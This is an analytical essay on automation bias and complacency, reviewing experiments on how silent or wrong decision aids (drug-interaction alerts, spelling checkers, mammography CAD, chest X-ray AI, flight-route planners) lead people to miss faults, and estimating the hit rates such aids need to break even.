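Alberdi and colleagues take a position close to Moray's. They call reliance that fits a rational way of making decisions "normative reliance" and describe two ways it can produce omission errors. In one, users correctly learn that places without a prompt seldom contain a target, so they search those places less. This is especially likely if dealing with all the prompts already takes most of their time.

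Users may search as thoroughly as ever but demand stronger evidence before they act without a prompt. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on a mammogram and puts the chance of cancer at 10 percent. She recalls women for more tests when the chance is above 5 percent, so without a computer aid she would recall this woman. If the aid has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, its silence lowers the chance to 2.4 percent, and she doesn't recall her. She has reasons to be strict, since a screening program that recalls too many women can't cope with the real cases.

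Her reasoning is sound only if the 80 percent applies to faint shadows. If the aid catches only 30 percent of cancers that look like this one, the chance of cancer after silence is about 8 percent, and she should recall the woman. Alberdi and colleagues note that an aid can in this way reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. An aid that reduces the number of misses can still do more harm than good overall if the cancers it causes readers to miss are the more dangerous ones.

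To rely on the critic's silence as much as they should, people therefore need to know its hit rate, preferably for each kind of fault. They can learn this from experience only if they find out about the misses. Onnasch and colleagues call such feedback critically important, because an operator who overlooks a failure that the alarm also missed often doesn't know that anything went wrong.

The problem gets worse as people check less. Out of 100 faults, the critic in the running example flags 80. A doctor who catches 12 of the other 20 knows of 92 faults, so the critic's hit rate appears to her to be 87 percent. If she catches only four, it appears to be 95 percent. If she stops checking and hears nothing more about her patients, she knows only of the faults the critic flagged, and its hit rate appears to be 100 percent.

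The laboratory evidence doesn't show people being fooled to this extent. Skitka's students underestimated how reliable their monitor was, and so did the students with the two best alarms in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues. Those students also adjusted their checking to the alarm's reliability without any feedback on misses. But the experimenters had told both sets of students that the system was imperfect, and the gauges were in plain view, so anyone who glanced at the right moment could see a miss.

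A doctor can learn within a week that many of the critic's warnings are wrong, because false alarms appear on her screen immediately. But she can work for years without learning how many faults it misses. She has to recognize a dangerous drug combination before she can know that the critic missed it, and the harm may appear weeks later at another hospital or never be traced to the prescription.

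## What changes in a person's checking when no warning appears?

When a doctor signs a dangerous prescription that triggered no alert, the record shows her signature but not how she checked. She may never have looked at the patient's other medicines. She may have had a slight doubt about the combination and dropped it because the software showed no warning. Or she may have read the relevant line without taking it in, or been distracted by a pointless alert about another drug. The omission error is the same in each case, but a reminder to look at the medication list would not help a doctor who had just read it.

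The evidence is strongest for reduced looking, because eye trackers and software logs can record it. The other three mechanisms are harder to observe, and researchers mostly infer them from errors that reduced looking doesn't explain.

### Less looking

In an early demonstration, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's hit rate was constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

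After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant hit rate were catching substantially fewer of its misses than people whose routine had a changing one. The delay suggests that the constant group learned to check less during the session. Surprisingly, that group included people whose routine had a low hit rate, so a consistent machine may make people check less even if it performs poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, in which students with the weakest alarm looked at the gauges about as often as students with no alarm. But a prescription critic applies the same rules all day, so it resembles the constant routine more than the changing one.

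Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured how much people checked when they used an actual critic. They analyzed the software logs from their 2017 experiment, in which 120 medical students prescribed for fictional patients. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A built-in drug reference had the information needed to spot the danger, and the experimenters told the students to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

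Each student worked with the critic switched off, with the critic flagging the dangerous drug, and with the critic flagging a safe drug but not the dangerous one.

| | Critic off | Critic flagged the dangerous drug | Critic missed the dangerous drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students opened the reference page for that drug | 47.1% of scenarios | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Share of task time spent in the reference, if they opened it at all | 34% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

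The students used the alerts to decide what to check. When the critic missed the dangerous drug, they opened that drug's reference page only a third as often as they did with no critic. They still used the reference when the critic gave a false alert, opening the page for the safe drug it had flagged in 48.9 percent of those scenarios. They were therefore about three times as likely to look up a wrongly flagged drug as a missed one.

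Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect of silence. When the critic was off, the experimenters advised students to use the reference to manage errors, which may have raised the 47.1 percent. The critic that missed the dangerous drug also always gave a false alert in the same scenario, so a student who had just dealt with that alert may have thought she had found the only problem with the list. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of the missed alert and the false one. A better test would include scenarios in which the critic shows no alerts.

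### Are competing tasks necessary?

In the 1993 flight simulation, the effect disappeared when people only had to monitor the system. They then caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This supports the view that people miss failures because other work draws their attention away.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In its model, automation bias depends on similar attentional processes, and both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. For example, an operator with a reliable automated monitor shifts her attention to a demanding joystick task, but she has no reason to shift it if nothing else needs her attention.

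In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students checked much less when the critic was on, even though they had no second task and no deadline. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in other single tasks, such as detecting cancer on scans and reading computer-interpreted heart traces.

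The students opened the relevant page less often with the critic than without it, which is complacency in the ordinary sense of checking too little. A defender of the attentional model could reply that these are cases of automation bias, and that the model's strict claim about competing tasks concerns only complacency. But that reply saves the claim only by narrowing it to exclude some cases of checking too little.

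The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the effort a check takes matters more than the number of tasks. Someone who only has to watch a few gauges can check them with almost no effort. A prescriber has to open a page, read it and compare it with the patient's history, then do the same for the next drug. This is work even when nobody interrupts her, and she can take the critic's silence as an excuse to skip it. Competing tasks would then be one thing that makes checking take more effort.

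Simple overload doesn't explain the students' errors well either. They found the scenarios with eight medicines more demanding than those with three, and spent a smaller share of their time consulting the reference. But when the critic missed the dangerous drug, they prescribed it in 75 percent of the eight-medicine scenarios and 79 percent of the three-medicine ones.

### Knowledge that people don't use

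Less checking, as measured by the logs, explains less than half of the increase in prescribing errors in this experiment. Students prescribed the dangerous drug in 47 percent of scenarios with the critic off and 77 percent when it was on but gave no warning. If the silent critic had only made students open the page less often, and the error rates of those who opened it and those who didn't had stayed as they were with the critic off, the overall error rate would have risen to about 54 percent. That accounts for 7 of the 30 percentage points, or about 12 if the calculation uses the error rates with the silent critic instead.

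Much of the rest came from students who did not open the page. With the critic off, students left the page unopened in 127 scenarios and avoided the dangerous drug in 54 of them, presumably because many of them knew the drug or noticed something in the patient's history. When the critic missed the drug, they left the page unopened in 203 scenarios and avoided the drug in only 35.

The students knew the same pharmacology in every scenario, so either they thought less about each drug when the critic was on, or they had doubts and didn't act on them. We can't tell which from the logs, because neither involves opening a page.

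### Looking without taking it in

When students opened the right page, they still prescribed the dangerous drug in 35 percent of scenarios with the critic off and 46 percent of scenarios where the critic missed the drug. Lyell and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite an explanation by Manzey's group that people with an automated aid put less mental effort into processing the information they look up.

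The experiment is only weak evidence that the critic's silence made this worse. Students opened the right page in just 37 of the scenarios where the critic missed the drug, so the difference between 35 and 46 percent could easily be due to chance. The 35 percent also shows that people often misread or misapply a drug reference with no machine involved.

A separate analysis of the same experiment fits Manzey's explanation better. Students who made omission errors reported a lower mental load than those who avoided them. One would expect a lower load if they had relaxed, and a higher one if the task had overwhelmed them. However, the lower load could partly be a result of missing the fault, since students who noticed it then had to work out what to do about it, which may be demanding.

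A log of opened pages overstates how much people check, which makes a critic harder to evaluate. A hospital could require its doctors to open the reference before signing and record perfect compliance, even if many of them overlooked the warning on the page.

### A higher threshold for doubtful signs

A person may also notice the sign but decide it isn't strong enough to act on without a prompt. One example is the radiologist who let a faint shadow pass because the computer aid had not marked it.

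In the breast-screening procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a reader who saw a moderately suspicious feature could put off deciding whether to recall the woman until the computer's prompts appeared, and then not recall her if there was no prompt. This broke no rule, and the reader might not realize that she would have recalled the same woman without the aid. Alberdi and colleagues distinguish this from a more obvious misuse of the aid, in which a reader decides to recall a woman before seeing the prompts and reverses that decision afterwards. The procedure did not allow such reversals, and a reader could recognize that she had made one.

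This matters for human-first critics because a person may submit a proposal before deciding whether it is right. A doctor who doubts a dose, for example, can enter it anyway and let the software decide by waiting to see whether it objects, even though she formally proposed first.

There is little direct evidence for a raised threshold. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that computer aids cause misses by raising the threshold and by reducing search. Eye tracking wouldn't reveal a raised threshold, because the reader would look at the shadow as carefully as ever. An experimenter would have to ask readers how suspicious they found each feature, then compare how suspicious it had to be before they acted with and without the aid. In the prescribing results, students caught fewer dangers from their own knowledge, which could reflect a higher threshold but could equally reflect less thought about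 each drug.

### Attention used up by other warnings

The machine's prompts and alerts can cause omission errors even in people who don't rely on its silence. Radiologists tend to want an explanation for every prompt on a mammogram, including the false ones. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots must treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as a genuine alert that needs immediate action. Responding to these prompts and messages leaves less time to search the rest of the image or the sky.

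If prompts use up attention, people should sometimes do worse even on cases where the machine is right, a prediction that doesn't follow from reliance on silence. Alberdi and colleagues say their breast-screening study strongly supports this prediction. They describe how a correct prompt can lose its value when obviously false prompts surround it, because the reader concludes that the prompts in that image mean nothing.

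In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, whenever the critic missed the dangerous drug, the students had a false alert to deal with. Some of the errors that seem to come from trusting the critic's silence may therefore have come from the distraction of a false alert. Prescription software often comments a great deal, but a critic that rarely comments should cause little distraction of this kind.

### Is missing advice less harmful than wrong advice?

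Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of missing advice and wrong advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then failed without warning. When it failed, one group got no advice and another got wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

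Missing advice and wrong advice both slowed diagnosis and increased workload. Accuracy fell modestly when advice disappeared and much more when it was wrong. Wickens and colleagues attribute the delay and lost accuracy after advice disappeared to complacency, and conclude that wrong advice is the more serious problem. The students in Skitka's study also made more commission errors than omission errors.

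When a critic misses a drug interaction, its silence gives the doctor no sign that she needs to check for herself, so we can't infer that the silence is relatively harmless. By contrast, when an aid that has always given a diagnosis suddenly gives none, the user can see that she will have to do the work herself. The participants in the process-control simulation knew this, so they could recover, though it took them some time.

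The experiment also measured only the first failure after a run of perfect advice. People who have seen a machine fail may behave differently, and how they change depends on the kind of failure. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied this with 68 people who monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. Normally a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss, so earlier studies couldn't separate the effect of the type of error from the effect of how noticeable it was. Jackson and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable.

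Misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts but changed behavior differently. People complied with warnings more often if the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often if it was prone to false alarms. This supports Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, and shows that researchers can't tell from a rating of general trust which of the two has changed.

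The result is encouraging in one respect, because people became less willing to rely on the aid's silence when they could see that it missed things. But they could see this because the experimenters had made the misses conspicuous. A doctor who seldom finds out what her critic missed may instead learn to ignore its alerts while still relying on their absence, like the prescribers Alshahrani and colleagues interviewed.

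A critic can give many false alarms and still have a low hit rate if it has many rules about trivial interactions but lacks rules about some dangerous ones. A person who relies on its silence might mistakenly reason that a machine that warns so often should miss very little.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, people follow a machine's cue, or its silence, without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they have attended to that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Weak bias fits Mosier and Skitka's account of automation as a mental shortcut, while strong bias suggests that people give the machine more authority than it deserves.

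In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the system's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive if it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They are answering the objection that it may be rational for experts who doubt their own estimates to defer to a system that has served them well. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI system's training data contain too few people with irregular incomes. He still accepts its poor rating of such an applicant, citing his good experience with the system. His lack of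 confidence in his own judgment doesn't excuse him, because he knew why the system was likely to be wrong in this case.

The loan officer is a convincing example, but the pathologists are a less clear one. Counting the 38 harmful changes as bias means judging each decision by its outcome, and sensible reliance on an imperfect machine also produces some bad outcomes. To show that the pathologists trusted the system too much, we would need to know whether they had reason to expect its advice to be worse than their own judgment in those cases.

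When a critic misses a fault and stays silent, people mostly err by failing to look again. A doctor who knows that two drugs clash will usually change the prescription before the critic sees it, so most of the faults that reach the critic are ones she hasn't noticed. If the critic is then silent, she has one less reason to look again and no rival answer to weigh against her own. In the prescribing experiment, students left the relevant page unopened in 85 percent of the scenarios where the critic missed the dangerous drug.

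But the four mechanisms don't fit neatly into the two kinds. Looking less is weak bias almost by definition. Looking without taking the information in falls somewhere between the two, because the person has consulted the evidence but may never have understood that it contradicted the machine. Losing attention to other warnings may not be bias at all, since Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They also require that someone with the right expertise could have recognized the contrary evidence, so they would not count a doctor's error as bias if the patient's HIV medicine appeared nowhere in the record.

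The raised threshold comes closest to strong bias. The doctor who enters a doubtful dose to see whether the software flags it has evidence against the dose in mind, but she lets the absence of an alert outweigh that evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak bias with negligence, but she did think about the dose. If the critic has no rule for that dose, her mistake is to treat the missing alert as a judgment that the dose is safe.

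## Do people miss more when a critic reviews entered work and stays silent?

Researchers studying drug prescribing, text editing and mammogram reading have compared people whose critic missed a fault with people who had no critic. In all three kinds of work, people overlooked more of these faults when they had the critic. The size of the effect varies a good deal, and so does the strength of the evidence that the critic's silence caused it.

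Most participants were checking material that someone else had supplied. The medical students entered drugs from a list, and the editors corrected a letter they hadn't written. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how well a doctor checks a drug she has chosen herself and has reasons to defend.

### Prescribing from a supplied list

In the prescribing experiment, software logs showed that students seldom looked up a drug that the critic had missed. Lyell and colleagues gave each student nine patients, with a short history and a list of drugs to prescribe for each. Junior doctors do much the same when they re-enter a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. Each list contained one dangerous drug, and a pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

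If an alert appeared after the student entered a drug, the student could remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason. The critic was off for three patients, flagged the dangerous drug for three, and missed it for three.

| What the critic did | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% of scenarios | 7.4% |
| Flagged the dangerous drug | 8.3% | 5.3% |
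| Missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one | 77.8% | 64.3% |

(The later log analysis gave 47 and 77 percent for the first and last rows. Those figures match the scenarios in which nothing interrupted the student.)

Correct alerts prevented most of the misses. When an alert failed to appear, the miss rate rose by almost 29 percentage points, even though the students had been told to always double-check with the drug reference.

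In a third of the scenarios, a dose calculation appeared while the student was reading about a drug, and the student had to solve it before continuing. These interruptions made no measurable difference to omission errors. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the half-finished orders on the screen helped students resume their work, which might be harder for a doctor called away to another patient.

### How many faults must the critic flag?

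These figures allow a rough estimate of how good the critic has to be before it does more good than harm. If its hit rate is h, students with the critic miss 8.3 percent of the dangers it flags and 77.8 percent of the others. To break even, their total has to equal the 49.1 percent they miss alone:

8.3h + 77.8(1 − h) = 49.1

h = (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) ≈ 0.41

The critic has to flag about 47 percent of the dangerous drugs in the short lists, 34 percent in the short lists with an interruption, and 41 percent in the long lists. These figures come from putting measured rates, instead of invented ones, into the general formula for joint misses.

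The four systems in British general practices flagged between 17 and 39 percent of the test cases, short of the 41 percent hit rate. If doctors behaved like these students, the best system would have made almost no difference, with 51 percent of dangers missed, and the worst would have raised the share missed to 66 percent. Practicing doctors know far more about drugs than students do, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to patients.

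In the experiment, the critic flagged the danger for half of the patients, and students missed 44 percent of the dangers overall when it was on. Even a critic this poor slightly reduced omission errors. If it had flagged 95 percent of the dangers, students would have missed about 12 percent, or only 13 percent even if they caught none of the dangers that the critic missed.

The calculation assumes that people check equally hard whatever the critic's hit rate, but they probably don't. In the gauge experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students seemed to check less when the alarm was more reliable. People who noticed that their critic missed half the dangers might check more than these students did, which would lower the break-even point.

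It also leaves out commission errors. Each time the critic missed a danger, it also wrongly flagged a safe drug, which students usually dropped. If leaving out a needed drug were as harmful as prescribing a dangerous one, the critic would have to flag about 67 percent of dangers to break even. For most drugs the two harms are not equal, but a hospital would still have to count some harm from the missing medicines.

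The same false alarms make it hard to say how much harm the silence did. If they caused half of the extra misses, silence alone would have raised the miss rate only to about 63 percent, and the break-even hit rate would be 26 percent instead of 41 percent. We can't determine the real split from the experiment. The combination of silence and false alarms may be fairly realistic for a noisy hospital system, but a break-even rate of 41 percent is probably too high for a critic that seldom comments.

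### Strong writers and the spelling checker

Spelling and grammar checkers are a more familiar kind of critic. In an experiment with Microsoft Word 2003, 65 university students edited a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word underlined, five correct passages that it underlined by mistake, and five errors that it did not underline, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their scores on university admission tests.

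Word's underlining helped both groups correct the errors it marked, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. But when the checker was off, the stronger writers found many more of the errors that Word left unmarked than the weaker writers did. With it on, the stronger writers left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers.

If a strong writer corrects everything the checker underlines but misses twice as many of the other errors as she would alone, the checker has to catch half of all errors to leave her no worse off. This holds whatever her original miss rate was, if all the errors are about equally hard. In another test, Word 2003 flagged only six of the 20 most common grammar errors, but that test left out ordinary misspellings, which a checker with a dictionary finds easily. A present-day language model would also catch many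 errors like "role-out", so the experiment is better evidence of how people treat unmarked text than of how many errors a modern checker misses.

The "twice" figure is also imprecise, because it comes from only about 33 stronger writers, split between the two conditions, who each faced five unflagged errors. The letter contained false alarms too, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of silence any better than the prescribing experiment can.

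The researchers thought the better writers lost more because they had become lazy and were counting on the software. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) offers a different explanation. A weak writer would have missed the hard errors anyway, so the checker's silence makes little difference to her. A strong writer notices a doubtful word, hesitates, and decides it is correct because it isn't underlined. This would be another case of the raised threshold, and it doesn't require laziness. The Word results fit both explanations.

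Gadala and colleagues used the Word experiment to plan their own, in which 47 people edited passages with a simulated spelling checker. It highlighted suspect words in red but offered no corrections. Each person used it at two settings. In each easy passage, the sensitive setting flagged all 13 target misspellings and nine correct words. The other setting flagged seven of the misspellings and three correct words, and left six misspellings unmarked. The checker made nine mistakes per easy passage at either setting, but at the sensitive setting all nine were false alarms.

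On these passages, the better editors left 30 percent fewer errors with the sensitive setting. They seem to have handled six extra false alarms better than six silent misses. The weaker editors did better with the less sensitive setting, presumably because they were worse at recognizing false alarms. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting made little difference to the better editors.

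This is suggestive, but nobody edited without the checker. Better editors may have left more errors at the less sensitive setting because the checker didn't flag those errors, not because its silence made them search less. The evidence that the best setting depends on skill is also mixed. Gadala and colleagues tested this in eight ways, varying the measure of skill, the difficulty of the passage and the definition of an error, and only one result was statistically significant. Their analyses that also let the effect of skill vary with the text's difficulty gave stronger support.

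The participants couldn't tell which setting suited them. The 35 who expressed a preference chose the setting with which they had made fewer errors no more often than chance would predict, and better spellers were no better at choosing than the others.

*Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a 2022 doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, reports a series of experiments in which people judged which of two similar sentences was better, or whether a single sentence was correct, with help from an imperfect writing aid. They could recognize how well the aid was doing without any feedback. This seems to contradict the point above, but the aid made suggestions and estimated how likely they were to be right, so people had something to judge. People who can tell that an aid's suggestions are good may still not know how many errors they overlook because they use it.

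*Effects of trust and perceived self efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), which grew out of that thesis, examined what makes people accept such suggestions. People followed the aid's advice more closely when it was more reliable. Their earlier trust in similar systems also affected how much they followed it, but there was no evidence that their belief in their own ability did. Participants were overconfident overall, though they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The experiment measured how people respond to advice, so it is only indirect evidence about silence, but it gives no reason to expect that confident writers will rely less on a checker.

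The unaided baseline in all such work has a further problem, because almost everyone has used a spelling checker for years and this may have changed how well they spell without one. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 88 people and found that, among those who noticed and corrected few of their errors, regular users of spelling checkers spelled much worse than non-users. Poor spellers may be more likely to use a checker. But if the habit weakens spelling, a comparison with the same people's unaided performance today will understate the harm the checker has done.

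### Cancers with no mark

Mammograms provide a purer test of silence because the software sometimes puts no marks on an image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied one such program, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The program, from the early 2000s, marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It placed about two marks on the average case, so most of its marks were false and a case with none stood out.

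A British trial had already found that the program made no significant difference, on average, to how many cancers readers detected, but the trial included few cancers that the program had missed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 cases, 30 with cancer. The program had missed 20 of the cancers, marking nothing in nine of those cases and only the wrong places in the other 11.

Twenty film readers who had taken part in the trial examined these cases with the program's marks. They were told to look at the films as usual before looking at the marks. They recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer for further tests. This was so low that the researchers suspected the cases might be very difficult, so they gave the same films to 19 other readers without the program. This group recalled 68 percent.

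| Case | Number of cases | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The gap is widest for the cancers with no marks. If false marks were the main problem, it should be widest for the cancers with marks in the wrong place. The two rows cover different cancers, so this isn't a strict test, but it is the best evidence in these experiments that silence does harm even without a false alarm.

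The bottom row shows a benefit of the same behavior. When there were no marks, readers with the program recalled about half as many women, both with cancer and healthy, as without it. Less searching or a raised threshold could explain this. Alberdi and colleagues also found a hint in the trial data that readers were reassured. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the program tended to move closer to "no recall" when they saw her films with it.

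Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how rare unmarked cancers are. If 1,000 women had films with no marks and two of them had cancer, then at the rates in the table, readers with the program would recall about 60 fewer healthy women and miss 0.5 more cancers on average. That is one extra missed cancer for every 120 needless recalls avoided. Some people would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, but the readers in the experiment didn't knowingly make it.

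The comparison has weaknesses. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they ran the group without the program afterwards to check a surprising result. That group also recalled nine percentage points more of the correctly marked cancers. This difference could be chance, but it could also mean that its readers were better or more inclined to recall. Subtracting it from the 25-point gap for the unmarked cancers leaves 16 points.

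Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, and based on their judgments, the researchers excluded six cases as probably invisible. That left only five unmarked cancers. Readers with the program still recalled fewer of these, 33 percent compared with 54 percent for readers without it.

The program had missed about a third of the cancers in each set used in the trial, but it missed two-thirds in the new set. The researchers had chosen the new cases so that readers wouldn't notice the change, so it would be unfair to call the readers careless. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. The readers had learned during the trial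 how far they could rely on the program's silence, and they kept relying on it when it was much less reliable.

A later analysis of the original trial, *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), looked for effects that the average had hidden. It could compare each reader's decisions with and without the program, because all 50 readers had seen all 180 cases both ways. For the 44 less able readers, the program raised the chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points. The program had marked most of the easier cancers and missed most of the harder ones.

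The gain per reading is tiny, but it applies to many more readings, so it adds up to about 32 extra detections in 1,980 readings, compared with 13 lost in 90. An average over all readers would show little effect, even though the program had made the best readers noticeably worse at the cases where their skill mattered most.

The result for the best readers calls for some caution because Povyakalo and colleagues chose those six by their scores without the program. Some of them probably had a lucky session and would have done worse on another reading, with or without the program. The researchers doubt this mattered much, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers they detected. The Word experiment measured skill with a separate test, and the stronger group still lost its advantage.

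### When the software says "Normal"

Image-reading software has improved greatly since ImageChecker, so it will miss less for a modern reader. People can still miss what it misses. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarizes more recent research on mammogram aids and describes much the same pattern as the older work. Correct prompts help people find cancers, and people miss more when the aid fails.

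In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with what they believed were results from different AI programs. The researchers had made up the results, which were "Normal" for four patients with lung cancer. The radiologists missed an estimated 2.7 percent of these cancers without AI, and between 20.7 and 33.0 percent after a false "Normal", depending on how the researchers presented the results.

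These cancers were easy to see, unlike many of those in the mammogram experiment, so a machine's miss can evidently do harm even when the reader wasn't already struggling. The break-even point also depends heavily on unaided skill. If the radiologists had caught every cancer of this kind that the AI flagged, the AI would have had to flag roughly 87 to 92 percent of them to leave the radiologists no worse off, compared with 41 percent for the medical students.

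Those percentages are very uncertain because they come from 20 readings per session (five radiologists and four such cancers), and the session without AI always came first. More importantly, the AI wasn't silent. "Normal" appeared on the image from the start, and the experimenter also read it aloud. A definite answer may well influence radiologists more than a blank screen would, so the experiment can't measure the effect of silence.

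### Errors of one's own

None of these experiments had people defend a plan they had made themselves. A student who entered the dangerous drug had not chosen it, and may have assumed that whoever wrote the list had a good reason for including it. A doctor's own thinking about a drug might protect her. But if she overlooked a fact about the patient, she may overlook it again when she rereads her order, and her reasons for choosing the drug may make her less willing to doubt it.

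The prescribing experiment contains a little evidence about people's own mistakes. Besides missing the dangers that Lyell and colleagues had planted, the students made 314 errors unrelated to the design, mostly slips in copying the list. The critic doesn't seem to have made them more careless in entering orders, since they made about 42 of these errors per 100 scenarios with the critic off, 25 when it flagged the dangerous drug, and 26 when it missed it.

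Part of the difference comes from safe drugs that students left out more often with the critic off, perhaps because the experimenters had advised them to look for errors themselves in that condition. Without those omissions, the figures are 19, 14 and 10 per 100, so the students still made fewer errors with the critic on. Lyell and colleagues did not test whether this difference was more than chance. The result does not support the worry that a critic makes first drafts worse, but copying a dose correctly from a list takes much less judgment than choosing the drug.

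## Does proposing first protect people from the machine's mistakes?

People who propose first can't copy the machine's answer, because they haven't seen it yet. A doctor who writes a prescription before seeing the software's output has had to think about the patient, so she may have information the software lacks. If the software gives her an answer first and it looks plausible, she may never think the case through herself.

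If this argument is right, the human-first order should help most on brittle cases. An experiment with airline pilots included one.

### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of airline flying. The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool, and all 30 worked through the same four cases.

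In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking points on a map, and the program filled in recommended altitudes, arrival time and remaining fuel. The second version also let the pilot ask for the shortest route that stayed within chosen limits on turbulence and precipitation. The third version had all of these functions and also showed a suggested route at the start of each case. All three gave access to the same weather data.

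The third case was a flight from Cyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The program planned routes as if the weather forecast were certain. By default it allowed no turbulence or precipitation, and with those defaults it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. A western route was better, although it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end.

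Four of the ten pilots who were automatically given the eastern route chose it, as did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who could only sketch. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

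That is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one. If the same five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, dividing the 20 at random would still put at least four of the five in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time. Adding the pilots who could request a route doesn't help, because a split at least as favorable to sketching as seven of 20 against one of ten would also occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. If the true rates were 40 and 10 percent, an experiment would need a little over 30 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

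### How the pilots came to accept it

The pilots in the automatic group considered alternatives to what they were given. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could request a route.

Several of them noted the eastern suggestion and then produced the western route, either by sketching it or by changing the limits. They rejected the western route only because of its turbulence and went back to the eastern one. They don't seem to have considered what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

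These pilots examined an alternative more critically than they examined the program's suggestion, so they accepted the suggestion by default. Their choice was a commission error because they followed a bad recommendation. It also involved something like an omission error, because the program showed the eastern route without warning about the storms on either side, and the pilots didn't raise the problem themselves.

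Sketching did not reliably prevent this. The sketcher who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking whichever next point looked safer, and never compared going east with going west. He also said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

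The first case gives better evidence that drawing a route can help. On a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, Illinois, all 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who had access to computer-generated routes took the program's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their routes took it, and six kept farther away. The difference was statistically significant.

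Layton and colleagues had the pilots think aloud, and their comments help explain the result. To continue a northern route, pilots who sketched their own had to zoom in on a point near the storms and choose the next leg. The close-up showed how near the shorter leg came to the bad weather, and these pilots began to wonder whether the storms might move farther than forecast. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

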